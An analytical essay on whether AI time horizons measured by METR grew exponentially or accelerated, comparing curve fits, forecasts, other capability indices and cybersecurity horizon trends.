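Nguyen and Fithian's ability scale provides a partial answer. In their model, a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. Lewis accepts that this kind of scale has equal units. Chess ratings work the same way, since a 100-point lead gives an expected result of about 64% whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. A jump therefore has a definite size on this scale. If β is 0.6, a step of 1.30 doublings multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2, which raises a 50% chance to just under 70%.

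But Lewis calls this "the right ruler for the wrong thing". It measures how likely a model is to pass METR's tasks, and a given rise in those odds could reflect a large or small gain in general capability. Refitting the same results can't settle which, because the answer depends on how METR's tasks relate to everything else AI might do. The objection therefore applies fully to claims that AI as a whole leapt forward with one release, but much less to the narrower claim that one model beat its predecessor on these tasks by more than the trend predicted.

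It also matters more for changes of slope than for jumps. Comparing growth in 2020 with growth in 2025 requires a doubling at a few seconds to be worth the same as a doubling at several hours, whereas comparing two consecutive steps only requires the scale to be roughly even over the short range they cover. The spline suggests that the scale is roughly even from 30 minutes up to the longest tasks in the suite. Lewis also accepts that people can sometimes rank gaps without measuring them. For example, the United States and North Korea plainly differ more in democracy than Iceland and the United States do.

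### A seam between short and long tasks

Lewis also proposes how uneven units could have produced the 2024 speed-up. METR's suite combines the single-step SWAA tasks, which make up roughly its shortest quarter, with longer tasks that require many actions in a row. Lewis argues that the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. If so, a constant rate of improvement would raise scores slowly while models were mastering the short tasks, and faster once they had moved on to the long ones.

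The argument works because small improvements compound. If a model's reliability on a single action rises from 98% to 99%, its odds of success on that action double. On a task of 50 such actions, its chance of success rises from 36% to 61%, and its odds rise by a factor of 2.7. That factor grows with the number of actions.

Lewis finds several signs of such a seam between the short and long tasks. Scores start to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where the short tasks end. The logistic curve predicts too many successes on short tasks, as it would if it used one slope for two sets of tasks that need different slopes. That would also explain why Opus 4.6's horizon fell when Barry erased its failures on easy tasks, because the curve could then follow the steeper slope of the long tasks.

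These signs show that the logistic curve fits the short tasks badly, but other results suggest that the seam has only a limited effect on the trend. When Barry dropped the SWAA tasks, horizons changed by less than 10%. In a later version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues also left out SWAA, which changed the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 by about 20%. On the same suite, growth since 2024 was about 80% faster than over the whole record.

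Liu and colleagues come closer to testing the idea, because their method estimates separately how sharply each task distinguishes strong models from weak ones. They still found exponential growth, with a doubling time of about six months. But they fitted one rate to the whole period, so they can't show whether it changed in 2024.

The seam also can't explain all of the speed-up, because models passed it too early. No SWAA task takes a person more than half a minute, and GPT-4 already had a horizon of several minutes in March 2023. Any bend the seam caused in the trend should therefore appear mainly around the time of GPT-4, but METR's doubling time is shorter for models since 2024 than for models since 2023 on both versions of the suite.

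## Which shape of growth fits the record best

If horizons began to grow faster in 2024, a single straight line on the logarithmic plot should predict recent models' horizons less accurately than a line with a bend. Analysts can test this by fitting several curves to the same horizons. METR made the first comparison in March 2025, when Kwa and colleagues fitted three curves to the horizons of 11 frontier models. The horizon gains the same number of minutes each year on a linear curve, doubles at regular intervals on an exponential, and reaches infinity at a fixed date on a hyperbola. The exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation, and the other two fitted poorly.

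Kwa and colleagues decided against more flexible curves. A double exponential, for example, can never fit worse than a plain exponential, because it includes the plain one as a special case, but with only 11 points its extra parameters would mostly fit noise. They thought growth might have sped up in 2024 but had too few models to tell. They left that question to a later change-point analysis, which tests whether and when a trend changes slope.

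A straight line on a log scale can fit well even if the trend has a bend. Suppose horizons grew by 1.7 doublings a year for five years and then twice as fast for 14 months, with no measurement error and evenly spaced releases. A straight line would still account for about 99% of the variation, because most of the variation is the growth that both periods share. METR's result ruled out linear growth, but not a recent change in the growth rate.

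### An S-curve with a ceiling

A year later, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) proposed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth was about to level off. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling, to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the latest of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. By their fit, the turning point after which growth slows had already passed, on 6 June 2025. METR rejects this shape because horizons have shown no sign of slowing and the ceiling can't be determined from the early part of an S-curve.

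The curve from Ge and colleagues had a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But measuring error in minutes gives the longest horizons nearly all the weight. If a curve puts GPT-4 at ten minutes instead of five, it is wrong by a factor of two but adds only five minutes of error. The same factor would add 137 minutes for GPT-5. METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in doublings, which sacrifices some accuracy on the 2025 models to fit the earlier ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors aren't directly comparable, and that they tested each curve only on the models used to fit it.

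Later models provide a fairer test. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the turning point. Measured horizons were around 100 minutes in June 2025, between o3 and Grok 4, so a turning point then implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. METR had already published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, before the preprint came out. That estimate was too uncertain to rule out the ceiling, but for Claude Opus 4.6 even the lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, exceeded it.

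Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate curve, which multiplies one S-curve for an AI model's basic abilities by another for its reasoning. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levelled off. The seven-month trend would have put the horizon at roughly five hours by then. In May, before the two curves diverged, METR had already reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, well above both. Ge and colleagues offered their curves as a plausible alternative, not as a rigorous forecast. The later measurements are strong evidence against a ceiling of a few hours, but not against a much higher one.

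### Eight curves and a six-month forecast

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, ran a more demanding comparison in April 2026. It scored each curve on models not yet included in the data used to fit it. Extra parameters always improve the fit to known data, but they improve a forecast only if they capture a pattern that continues.

Epoch fitted eight curves to METR's TH1.1 horizons, where y is the logarithm of the horizon and t is the number of years since the first model in the data.

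| Curve | Equation | What it means for horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | One exponential throughout |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each type of model | A level shift and a slope change |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with one break | At most one break, at a date chosen from the data |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Growth speeds up very gradually |
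| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The growth rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Growth speeds up at an adjustable rate |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | The logarithm itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The horizon becomes infinite at t₀ |

The reasoning split sorts models by how developers trained them. A conventional model released after the first reasoning models still belongs to the older line, so the two lines can overlap in time. The piecewise curve does not use information about training. It includes a break only if the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty for the extra parameters.

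Epoch tested the eight curves by expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted them to the horizons of models released up to January 2024 and compared their predictions with the horizons of later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the record. At each step it calculated the typical error for the next release and for all releases within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen the six-month error in advance as the main criterion, because shorter forecasts hardly test a curve and longer ones leave too few models to check.

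Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. One used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every calendar day a value. In the "daily max" version, each day's value is the best horizon available at the time, so the series rises in steps. In the "daily interpolated" version, a straight line joins each record to the next.

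Interpolation matters because a staircase can make more frequent releases look like faster progress. Suppose that horizons double every six months and developers release a model every six months, exactly on the trend. The best available model is then three months old on average, so the staircase averages half a doubling below the trend. If developers switch to monthly releases, the average age falls to two weeks and the gap shrinks to about a twelfth of a doubling. The staircase therefore rises by roughly 0.4 doublings relative to the trend, although the trend hasn't changed. Joining the records with straight lines puts every day on the trend in both periods. Epoch's main conclusions held in all four versions, so the acceleration it found doesn't come from a faster release schedule.

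Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of four measures, including METR's time horizon. Across those three, the best forecasts came from fitting separate trends to reasoning and conventional models. Reasoning models had a one-off gain over conventional ones, and their trend was two to three times as steep. For example, if conventional models doubled their horizons every nine months, reasoning models would double theirs every three to four and a half months.

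Cross-validation can't remove the advantage of hindsight from the split. Epoch chose the dividing line in 2026, already knowing that reasoning models had done well. An analyst in early 2024 had no reason to draw it there and couldn't have fitted a line to models that didn't exist yet. The test therefore shows that the split predicts well once a few reasoning models are known, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the break. Epoch also notes that developers changed several things in the same few months, so the split is more reliable for marking a period than for identifying a cause.

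### Why smooth curves did almost as well

On each measure alone, several of the smoothly accelerating curves also forecast well, and Epoch concluded that it couldn't pin down a precise growth rate. A bent line and a smooth curve are hard to tell apart over so short a record. If horizons grew by two doublings a year for 18 months and then by four a year for another 18, a suitable quadratic curve would stay within 0.19 doublings of that bent line throughout. Adding a level shift of half a doubling at the bend would make little difference, because a smooth curve can pass through the middle of the gap and miss by a quarter of a doubling on either side. The measurement error for a single model is about one doubling in either direction, so the data can't show which shape is right.

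The two curves separate slowly after the data end. In the version without a level shift, the quadratic is 0.85 doublings above the bent line after six months and 1.85 doublings, or a factor of 3.6, after a year. At Epoch's main forecasting distance, the gap is still smaller than the error in a single horizon measurement. A few new models could reveal the one-year gap, but a short record contains few forecasts that far ahead.

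Epoch's rule for deciding which curves were close to the best was also lenient. Epoch removed one observation at a time and recalculated the ranking, and counted a curve as competitive if it beat the leader in at least 5% of these trials. With fewer than 20 record-setting models, one trial is more than 5% of the total, so a curve could qualify by beating the leader only when one particular model was left out. This leniency fairly reflects how much the ranking depends on individual models, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between the leading curves.

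The eight-way comparison shows that a constant growth rate since 2023 predicts METR's horizons worse than an increasing one. It gives weaker evidence that the increase happened all at once.

### A record that starts at the bend

In February 2026, Jonas Moss reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, finding that a plain exponential fits the TH1.1 results as well as any of the alternatives. METR first estimates each model's horizon and then draws a line through the estimates. Moss instead estimated task difficulty, model ability and the trend in ability in one Bayesian model, so the uncertainty in each carries over into the forecasts.

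Moss tried four shapes for ability over time. A linear trend in ability corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, and a quadratic one to accelerating growth. A power law can curve upward or downward, and a saturating curve levels off. The four predicted withheld results almost equally well. Under the linear trend, horizons doubled every 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The power law showed no sign of growth slower than exponential.

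The four shapes give similar values for the past but very different forecasts. The table shows when three of them reach a horizon of one month and of 125 years, a length that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* associate with fully automated coding. Brackets show 95% credible intervals. Moss's dates imply a month of about 730 calendar hours rather than the 167 working hours that METR uses.

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
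|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either length. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. The Bayesian analysis started with a range of plausible dates, and METR's results hardly changed that range, so they contain almost no information about when such a date would come, or whether there is one.

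Moss warns that all these intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact. This probably matters little for the doubling time, since ErnestScribbler later found that it changes by less than 10% when the analysis includes the uncertainty in human times.

The two studies used different parts of the record. Epoch's comparison began with models from 2023. Moss's main analysis begins roughly where the trend bends, so it mostly covers growth after the pace changed, which a straight line describes well. When METR staff pointed out that older data were available, Moss added the earlier models. Those released before Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) produced a visible kink that a single smooth trend fits poorly. Moss didn't fit a line with a break to the combined data because the programs take so long to run, but noted that a break around o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model,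 looks better by eye than one straight line.

They also tested the curves differently. Moss withheld individual results and predicted them from all the others, including the same model's results on some two hundred other tasks. Those results are a good guide to the model's ability whatever the trend looks like, so the trend's shape barely affects the score. Epoch withheld every later model, which makes the shape matter much more, so it makes sense that Epoch could reject a constant rate since 2023 while Moss could not separate the four shapes. Neither study could tell the smooth accelerating curves apart.

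Moss's other main finding was that if tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, the hard ones pull the average success rate down. Moss estimated that a model's 80% horizon on a randomly chosen task is therefore about a tenth of its 80% horizon on a task of average difficulty. Moss first thought METR's figures were for tasks of average difficulty, but withdrew that description after METR's staff replied that their fitted curve includes both hard and easy tasks. The estimates still differ greatly. METR's method gives an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, and Moss's gives about 5 minutes. This difference affects the level of the trend much more than its shape. On the linear trend, using the definition that gives shorter horizons delays a one-month 80% horizon by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

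### Forecasts made in advance

A published forecast is a useful second test because, unlike a curve fitted to past horizons, it can't be adjusted to match the data.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, included a graph on which the 80% horizon accelerates to about four hours by the end of that year. That already looked unlikely in August, when GPT-5 reached 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model that METR had measured by December, reached 42 minutes on METR's later estimate, about 2.5 doublings below the curve on the graph.

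The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* later reported that the scenario's graph was drawn incorrectly. It compared METR's results with the central trajectory of the forecasting model behind the scenario and found that the 80% horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of that trajectory, though more slowly than the graphed one. The published curve was therefore wrong, but the correction only partly supports accelerating growth. Over less than a year, a moderately accelerating curve and a plain exponential predict almost the same horizons, and the 2025 results fit both.

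The newest measurements are a better test, because the doubling time would keep shrinking if growth were accelerating. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026. That is about 110 days, which is within the interval of 107 to 161 days that METR gave in January for models since 2023. A constant pace over the whole period would explain both figures. Growth may have sped up slightly in 2026, but not enough to be visible in these figures.

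*AI 2027*'s original curve also remains above the record. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart to the models of autumn 2026. The curve's values were about three times as long, a lead of roughly one and a half doublings. The extrapolation is indirect because it converts scores on another index into horizons.

The scenario's boldest claim is that in 2027 AI systems will complete tasks that take people years. Naam's extrapolated horizons were about 5 and 11 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is between 7.5 and 8.6 doublings longer. To reach that length by the end of 2027, the 80% horizon would have to double about every two months on average. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would take until around early 2029. By late 2027 the two forecasts will differ by several doublings, far more than the measurement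 error, so the data should distinguish them if METR can still measure horizons that long.

Cotra's forecasts bear on how far a single release should change a prediction. In January, her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. After METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Starting from 12 hours in February and doubling every 3.6 months gives 96 hours at the end of December. Her new forecast therefore amounted to treating the whole jump to Opus 4.6 as lasting and continuing the fast trend from there.

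The highest horizon in the November update, 27 hours, is much closer to her first forecast. This suggests that she gave too much weight to the step up to Opus 4.6, though the change of suite makes the comparison uncertain. Her forecasts also run to the end of December. If the model with the 27-hour horizon was released in early September, another four months at the recent pace would bring the record to about 57 hours. That would be above her January 80th percentile of 40 hours but well below her March guess.

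A forecast of slower growth has done no better so far. *METR Time Horizons* estimated in early 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the November figure shows no slowdown yet, though the forecast period has another year left.

Moss's linear trend also did well on this test. A horizon that started at five hours with Opus 4.5 and doubled every 4.3 months would have reached about 22 hours by early September 2026. The measured horizon was 27 hours, which is 0.3 doublings higher. So far, extrapolating the recent pace has predicted the horizon better than the forecasts of a sharp acceleration, a large jump or an early ceiling, but the comparison covers less than a year.

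### Horizons that become infinite

One argument for faster-than-exponential growth doesn't depend on the fit. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do everything an expert can, at a given success rate, would have an infinite horizon at that rate, because it would succeed on tasks of any length. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if developers ever build such a system, growth must become faster than exponential at some point before then. The argument doesn't establish when this would happen, and horizons could follow an exponential until shortly before such a system is built.

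Cotra gives a practical reason the bend might come early. Software projects that take months usually consist of smaller pieces that different people can do, so agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might complete projects of almost any size by dividing them up. She doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

A stronger version of the argument compares AI with people at every task length. METR measures the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, but people fail long tasks too. Kwa and colleagues calculated the same horizon for the people whose attempts were used to time the tasks, and it was only about 1.5 hours. One online reanalysis therefore proposed measuring the longest task at which an AI still succeeds more often than people do.

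With logistic curves for both, this horizon is the length at which the curves cross:

log2(t) = (α − α_h)/(β − β_h)

As before, α and β describe the AI's curve, while α_h and β_h describe the human one. People's success rates fall more slowly than the AI's as tasks get longer, so β_h is smaller than β. If β keeps falling in newer models, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the crossing point grows without limit, while the ordinary horizon keeps growing smoothly. The table shows this with made-up values for the AI, a human horizon of 90 minutes and a β_h of 0.3.

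| AI's 50% horizon | AI's β | Longest task at which the AI beats people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.60 | 40 minutes |
| 2 hours | 0.50 | 3 hours |
| 4 hours | 0.40 | 76 hours |
| 5 hours | 0.35 | about 6,900 hours |
| 5 hours or more | 0.30 | no limit |

The divergence occurs only if β falls. If β stays constant, the human-relative horizon also grows exponentially, but faster than the ordinary horizon. With β at 0.6 and β_h at 0.3, it would double twice as often.

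The evidence that β falls is weak. Across companies, the downward trend became statistically significant only with Claude Opus 4.5. A large ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons means a small β, and that model's original ratio was more than ten, where five is typical. At the time, METR's fitting program was still mistakenly pulling every β towards zero, which METR corrected in March 2026. Failures on a few easy tasks also flatten a strong model's curve. And when Alexander Barry tested different versions of the curve on unseen tasks, he got the best predictions by giving every model the same β, which leaves no downward trend to extrapolate.

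The human curve is even less certain. With METR's human data, Opus 4.5's horizon on the proposed measure was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure drops to 36 minutes. The analyst who proposed the measure warned against taking the larger figure literally and called for better human data.

There are good reasons to think METR's workers could have done better. Their pay rewarded guessing quickly or quitting hard tasks early, because they could earn more on the next one. Some may also have been interrupted or bored. Kwa and colleagues had expected a human horizon of about eight hours, the most time they paid for on each task, and they consider 1.5 hours artificially low. An AI that overtakes these workers on long tasks has overtaken people who often had little reason to finish. The divergence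 could be a real feature of AI progress, but these data can't show that it is.

### What a test of shape can detect

A lasting change of slope affects many models, so their errors partly average out. A rough estimate assumes six models before a break and six after it, evenly spaced over 18 months on each side, with independent errors of up to one doubling either way. Fitting a separate line to each group then gives a margin of error of about 1.1 doublings a year for the difference between the slopes. A change from two doublings a year to four would be clearly detectable.

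A level shift at the same break is harder to detect, because it is the gap between the end of one fitted line and the start of the other, where both lines are least certain. With the same twelve models, the margin of error for the gap is about one doubling. Errors that all the models share would cancel and narrow that margin, but a shift of half a doubling could still easily go unnoticed. Epoch found that reasoning models brought both a level shift and a faster trend, and the evidence for the faster trend is therefore stronger.

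A step at one particular release is even harder to detect. When the model is new, there is only one horizon estimate, and it would have to be about 1.4 doublings above the trend to stand out from measurement error. Confirming a smaller step requires several later models that stay above the old trend line and are measured on the same tasks. This wasn't done for Opus 4.6, because METR soon declared its estimates above 16 hours unreliable and had changed the task suite by November.

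Cross-validation also can't test a curve with a separate step for every release. Such a curve would pass through every point in the record but give no prediction for the next model. To make a theory of jumps testable, researchers have to specify beforehand which releases should bring jumps.

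## Whether other measures of capability show the same break

If a jump or a change of slope reflects AI ability in general, it should appear at about the same time on measures built from other tasks. If it appears only in METR's horizons, the cause is more likely to be METR's tasks or the particular skills they test.

### Epoch's other three measures

In its April 2026 comparison of growth curves, Epoch AI examined three measures besides METR's horizon. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. Epoch can then compare a model tested mainly on hard benchmarks with one tested mainly on easy ones. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

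The best conventional models gained 6 points a year on this index, while the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Progress in mathematics also sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch's mathematics index uses models' results on individual questions, from competition problems to the much harder FrontierMath set.

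The exception was WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, where a single straight line fitted best. Epoch offers two explanations. The first is that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under such limits. The second is that there is too little data, because the record covers only about a year before reasoning models. If releases come at a steady rate, having one year of earlier data instead of two makes the error in the earlier slope nearly three times as large, so a real break could easily go undetected.

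The measures that show faster progress mostly test programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted with reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to verify. The agreement between the three measures is therefore good evidence that METR's choice of tasks did not create the faster pace, but weak evidence that progress sped up on all kinds of work.

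### What reasoning training added

Epoch's scores also allow a more direct comparison of conventional and reasoning models, because some developers released one of each, built on the same underlying model, within a few weeks of each other. Differences in score within such a pair come mostly from the later stages of training and the reasoning model's extra thinking before each answer.

| Developer | Conventional model | Score | Reasoning model | Score | Gain |
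|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Jan 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Instruct (Jul 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (Jul 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |

A gain of six points equals a year of progress at the pace of conventional models, or five months at the pace of reasoning models. For both DeepSeek and Alibaba, the 90% confidence intervals of the company's two models don't overlap. Google's gain was much smaller, though the interval for its conventional model is wide.

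The leading models show a similar step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record of 130 from June 2024, and OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6 twelve weeks later. The old trend of 6 points a year predicts a gain of only 1.4 over that period, to 131.4. Even the lower end of o1-mini's interval, 133.0, is above that. This is better evidence for a level shift than any single step in METR's record, and the paired models also support a level shift.

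The pairs are weaker evidence about why growth stayed faster afterwards. Conventional models also seem to have started improving faster at about the same time. Their best score rose by 3.8 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or 3 a year. It then rose by 7.6 points in the eight months to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 a year. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks. But if conventional models did start improving faster in mid-2024, reasoning training can't fully explain the steeper trend.

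### Claude Opus 4.6 on the wider index

Claude Opus 4.6 was the largest recent step in METR's record. On Epoch's index it wasn't a record at all.

| Model | Release | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 150.0 | 148.0–152.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 153.3 | 151.7–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
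| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |

Opus 4.6 scored five points more than Opus 4.5, while the trend predicts a gain of 2.8 points over that time. However, Opus 4.5 had only matched GPT-5, which was released more than three months earlier, so part of the gain was catching up with the trend. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the trend predicts a gain of seven points, and the actual gain was five. Opus 4.6 was clearly better than its predecessor, but nothing on the wider index suggests that the frontier jumped in February 2026. Opus 4.6's unusually long horizon probably reflects both measurement error and particular strengths, such as optimisation tasks.

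Before METR published the horizon of Opus 4.6, a forum analyst tried to predict it from other benchmarks. The analyst added four newer benchmarks to Epoch's framework and estimated each model's ability from ten benchmarks of difficult reasoning or agentic work. The analyst then fitted a line relating ability to the logarithm of METR's horizon, using only eight models. The line matched the horizons of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 well, and predicted a far longer horizon for Opus 4.6 than the 7.9 hours that the analyst's followers expected on average.

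Almost all of this predicted jump came from one score, on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The analyst distrusted it because developers tend to publish results that make their models look good, and guessed a horizon of 8.7 hours instead. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, including an exceptional one on ARC-AGI-2. With these scores added, the method rated ARC-AGI-2 as easier than before and SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, as harder. The new ratings put Opus 4.6 slightly behind GPT-5.3 Codex, though neither model had changed.

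METR's corrected figure for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, roughly half a doubling above the analyst's guess. The guess was a respectable forecast given the measurement error. But a method can't confirm a jump of half a doubling if its ranking of two models depends on the release of a third.

### Horizons in other fields

METR's July 2025 study estimated horizons in other fields by assigning human times to the questions and tasks in existing benchmarks. The horizons followed similar exponential trends but differed greatly in length. In early results, horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and video understanding were fairly close to those for software. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were the outlier, at about a hundredth of the length.

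A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, or nearly four years of growth at one doubling every seven months and two years at one every 3.6 months. METR still expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons in fields at such different levels all grow exponentially, exponential growth is not limited to METR's software tasks. But their growth rates need not change at the same time, and a study from mid-2025 had few models from which to tell when a change occurred.

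Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, but progress there may still have been rapid throughout. The forum analyst cites horizon estimates for WeirdML tasks that double about every five months and were almost four times as long as METR's in early 2026.

The evidence of a bend is clearer in hacking. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity with the help of ten professional experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that horizons doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 onwards, but every 5.7 months from 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both had horizons of about three hours. For Opus 4.6 that is about a quarter of METR's figure, although the token budgets differ and METR's suite also includes cybersecurity tasks.

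### Does automation arrive abruptly?

All these measures track the best model over time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT, 2026) instead examines how the success rate changes with task length, which determines how suddenly a worker would notice that models had improved. The paper distinguishes two patterns. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from almost always failing at tasks of a certain length to almost always succeeding. In a rising tide, success rates improve gradually at every length.

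The team started from a US government catalogue of occupational tasks and kept those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. It wrote about 12,000 examples based on more than 6,000 of these tasks. For each example, five models from a pool of 41 wrote answers, and people with experience of the work rated them from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

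Models reached that standard 60% of the time, and task length made surprisingly little difference. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log odds of success by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the same increase lowered the log odds by 1.08 in METR's data, four times as much, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 34%.

Newer models raised the curve by a similar amount at every task length. Its slope was 0.27 for leading models from 2023 and 2024 and 0.28 for those from 2025. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to just over 70%. Separate estimates for each quarter stayed close to a steady trend, with no sign of a sudden rise. But the period begins only a few months before the first reasoning models, so the study can hardly test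 whether growth sped up when they arrived.

A crashing wave also isn't a jump in the sense of a level shift, since smooth growth in horizons can bring rapid change to a particular kind of work. Suppose METR's horizons double smoothly every 3.6 months and each agent's log odds of success fall by 0.6 per doubling of task length. The success rate on an individual task would then rise from 20% to 80% in about 17 months, or 32 months at the older doubling time of seven months. At the rate Mertens and colleagues measured, the same change would take more than seven years. The steepness of the curve therefore has a large effect on how rapid the change is.

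#### Why a flat curve gives a short doubling time

The study's figure for horizon growth looks inconsistent with such gradual change. The length of task that models complete at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's estimate of 3.6 months. Mertens and colleagues warn that this figure depends on the slope of the curve, and they prefer to measure progress by success rates.

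The reason is geometric. If log odds rise by δ a year at every task length and fall by β for each doubling of length, then

doubling time in months = 12·β/δ

When β is small, a slight upward shift in the curve moves its 50% crossing point far to the right. The table keeps the yearly improvement at 0.36, about the study's rate, and changes only the slope. A slope of 0.08 per doubling corresponds to the study's 0.27 per tenfold increase.

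| β per doubling of length | Doubling time | Success after a year on a task that starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 11 months | 68% |
| 0.08 | 2.7 months | 68% |
| 0.008 | 8 days | 68% |

In each row, users would see the same improvement. The study's own results show that the doubling time can mislead. For answers better than an average worker's, the doubling time was 1.6 months, the shortest of the three quality standards, but the failure rate took longest to halve at that standard. Comparing doubling times across measures is therefore fair only if their curves are about equally steep. The 2.7-month figure gives no reason to think that horizons on office work are growing faster than METR's.

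Errors in the reported task times tend to flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR. Subject matter alone can't explain it either, since the slope for computing and mathematics jobs was 0.29. The form of the tasks is a more plausible explanation. Every task came with all the necessary information, the models had no files or software to work with, and the instructions limited answers to 700 words. METR's long tasks consist of many dependent steps, and one early mistake can ruin the result. A task that takes a person a week but produces only two pages of work may not test the ability to complete such a sequence.

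### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

The strongest candidate for a jump at a single release is in cybersecurity. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested the claim by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released two weeks later, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

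Neither interval includes zero, so measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the result. The result also comes from many benchmarks, whereas METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 depended heavily on four tasks. But these benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can exploit a flaw, and the evidence about finding flaws is mixed. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Part of this increase may reflect effort rather than ability, because Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search. In the heavily audited code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

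The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured task length directly, using the 80% horizon. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of 8 months, and in February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for models since late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above the trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, a lead of seven months would be about 1.5 doublings.

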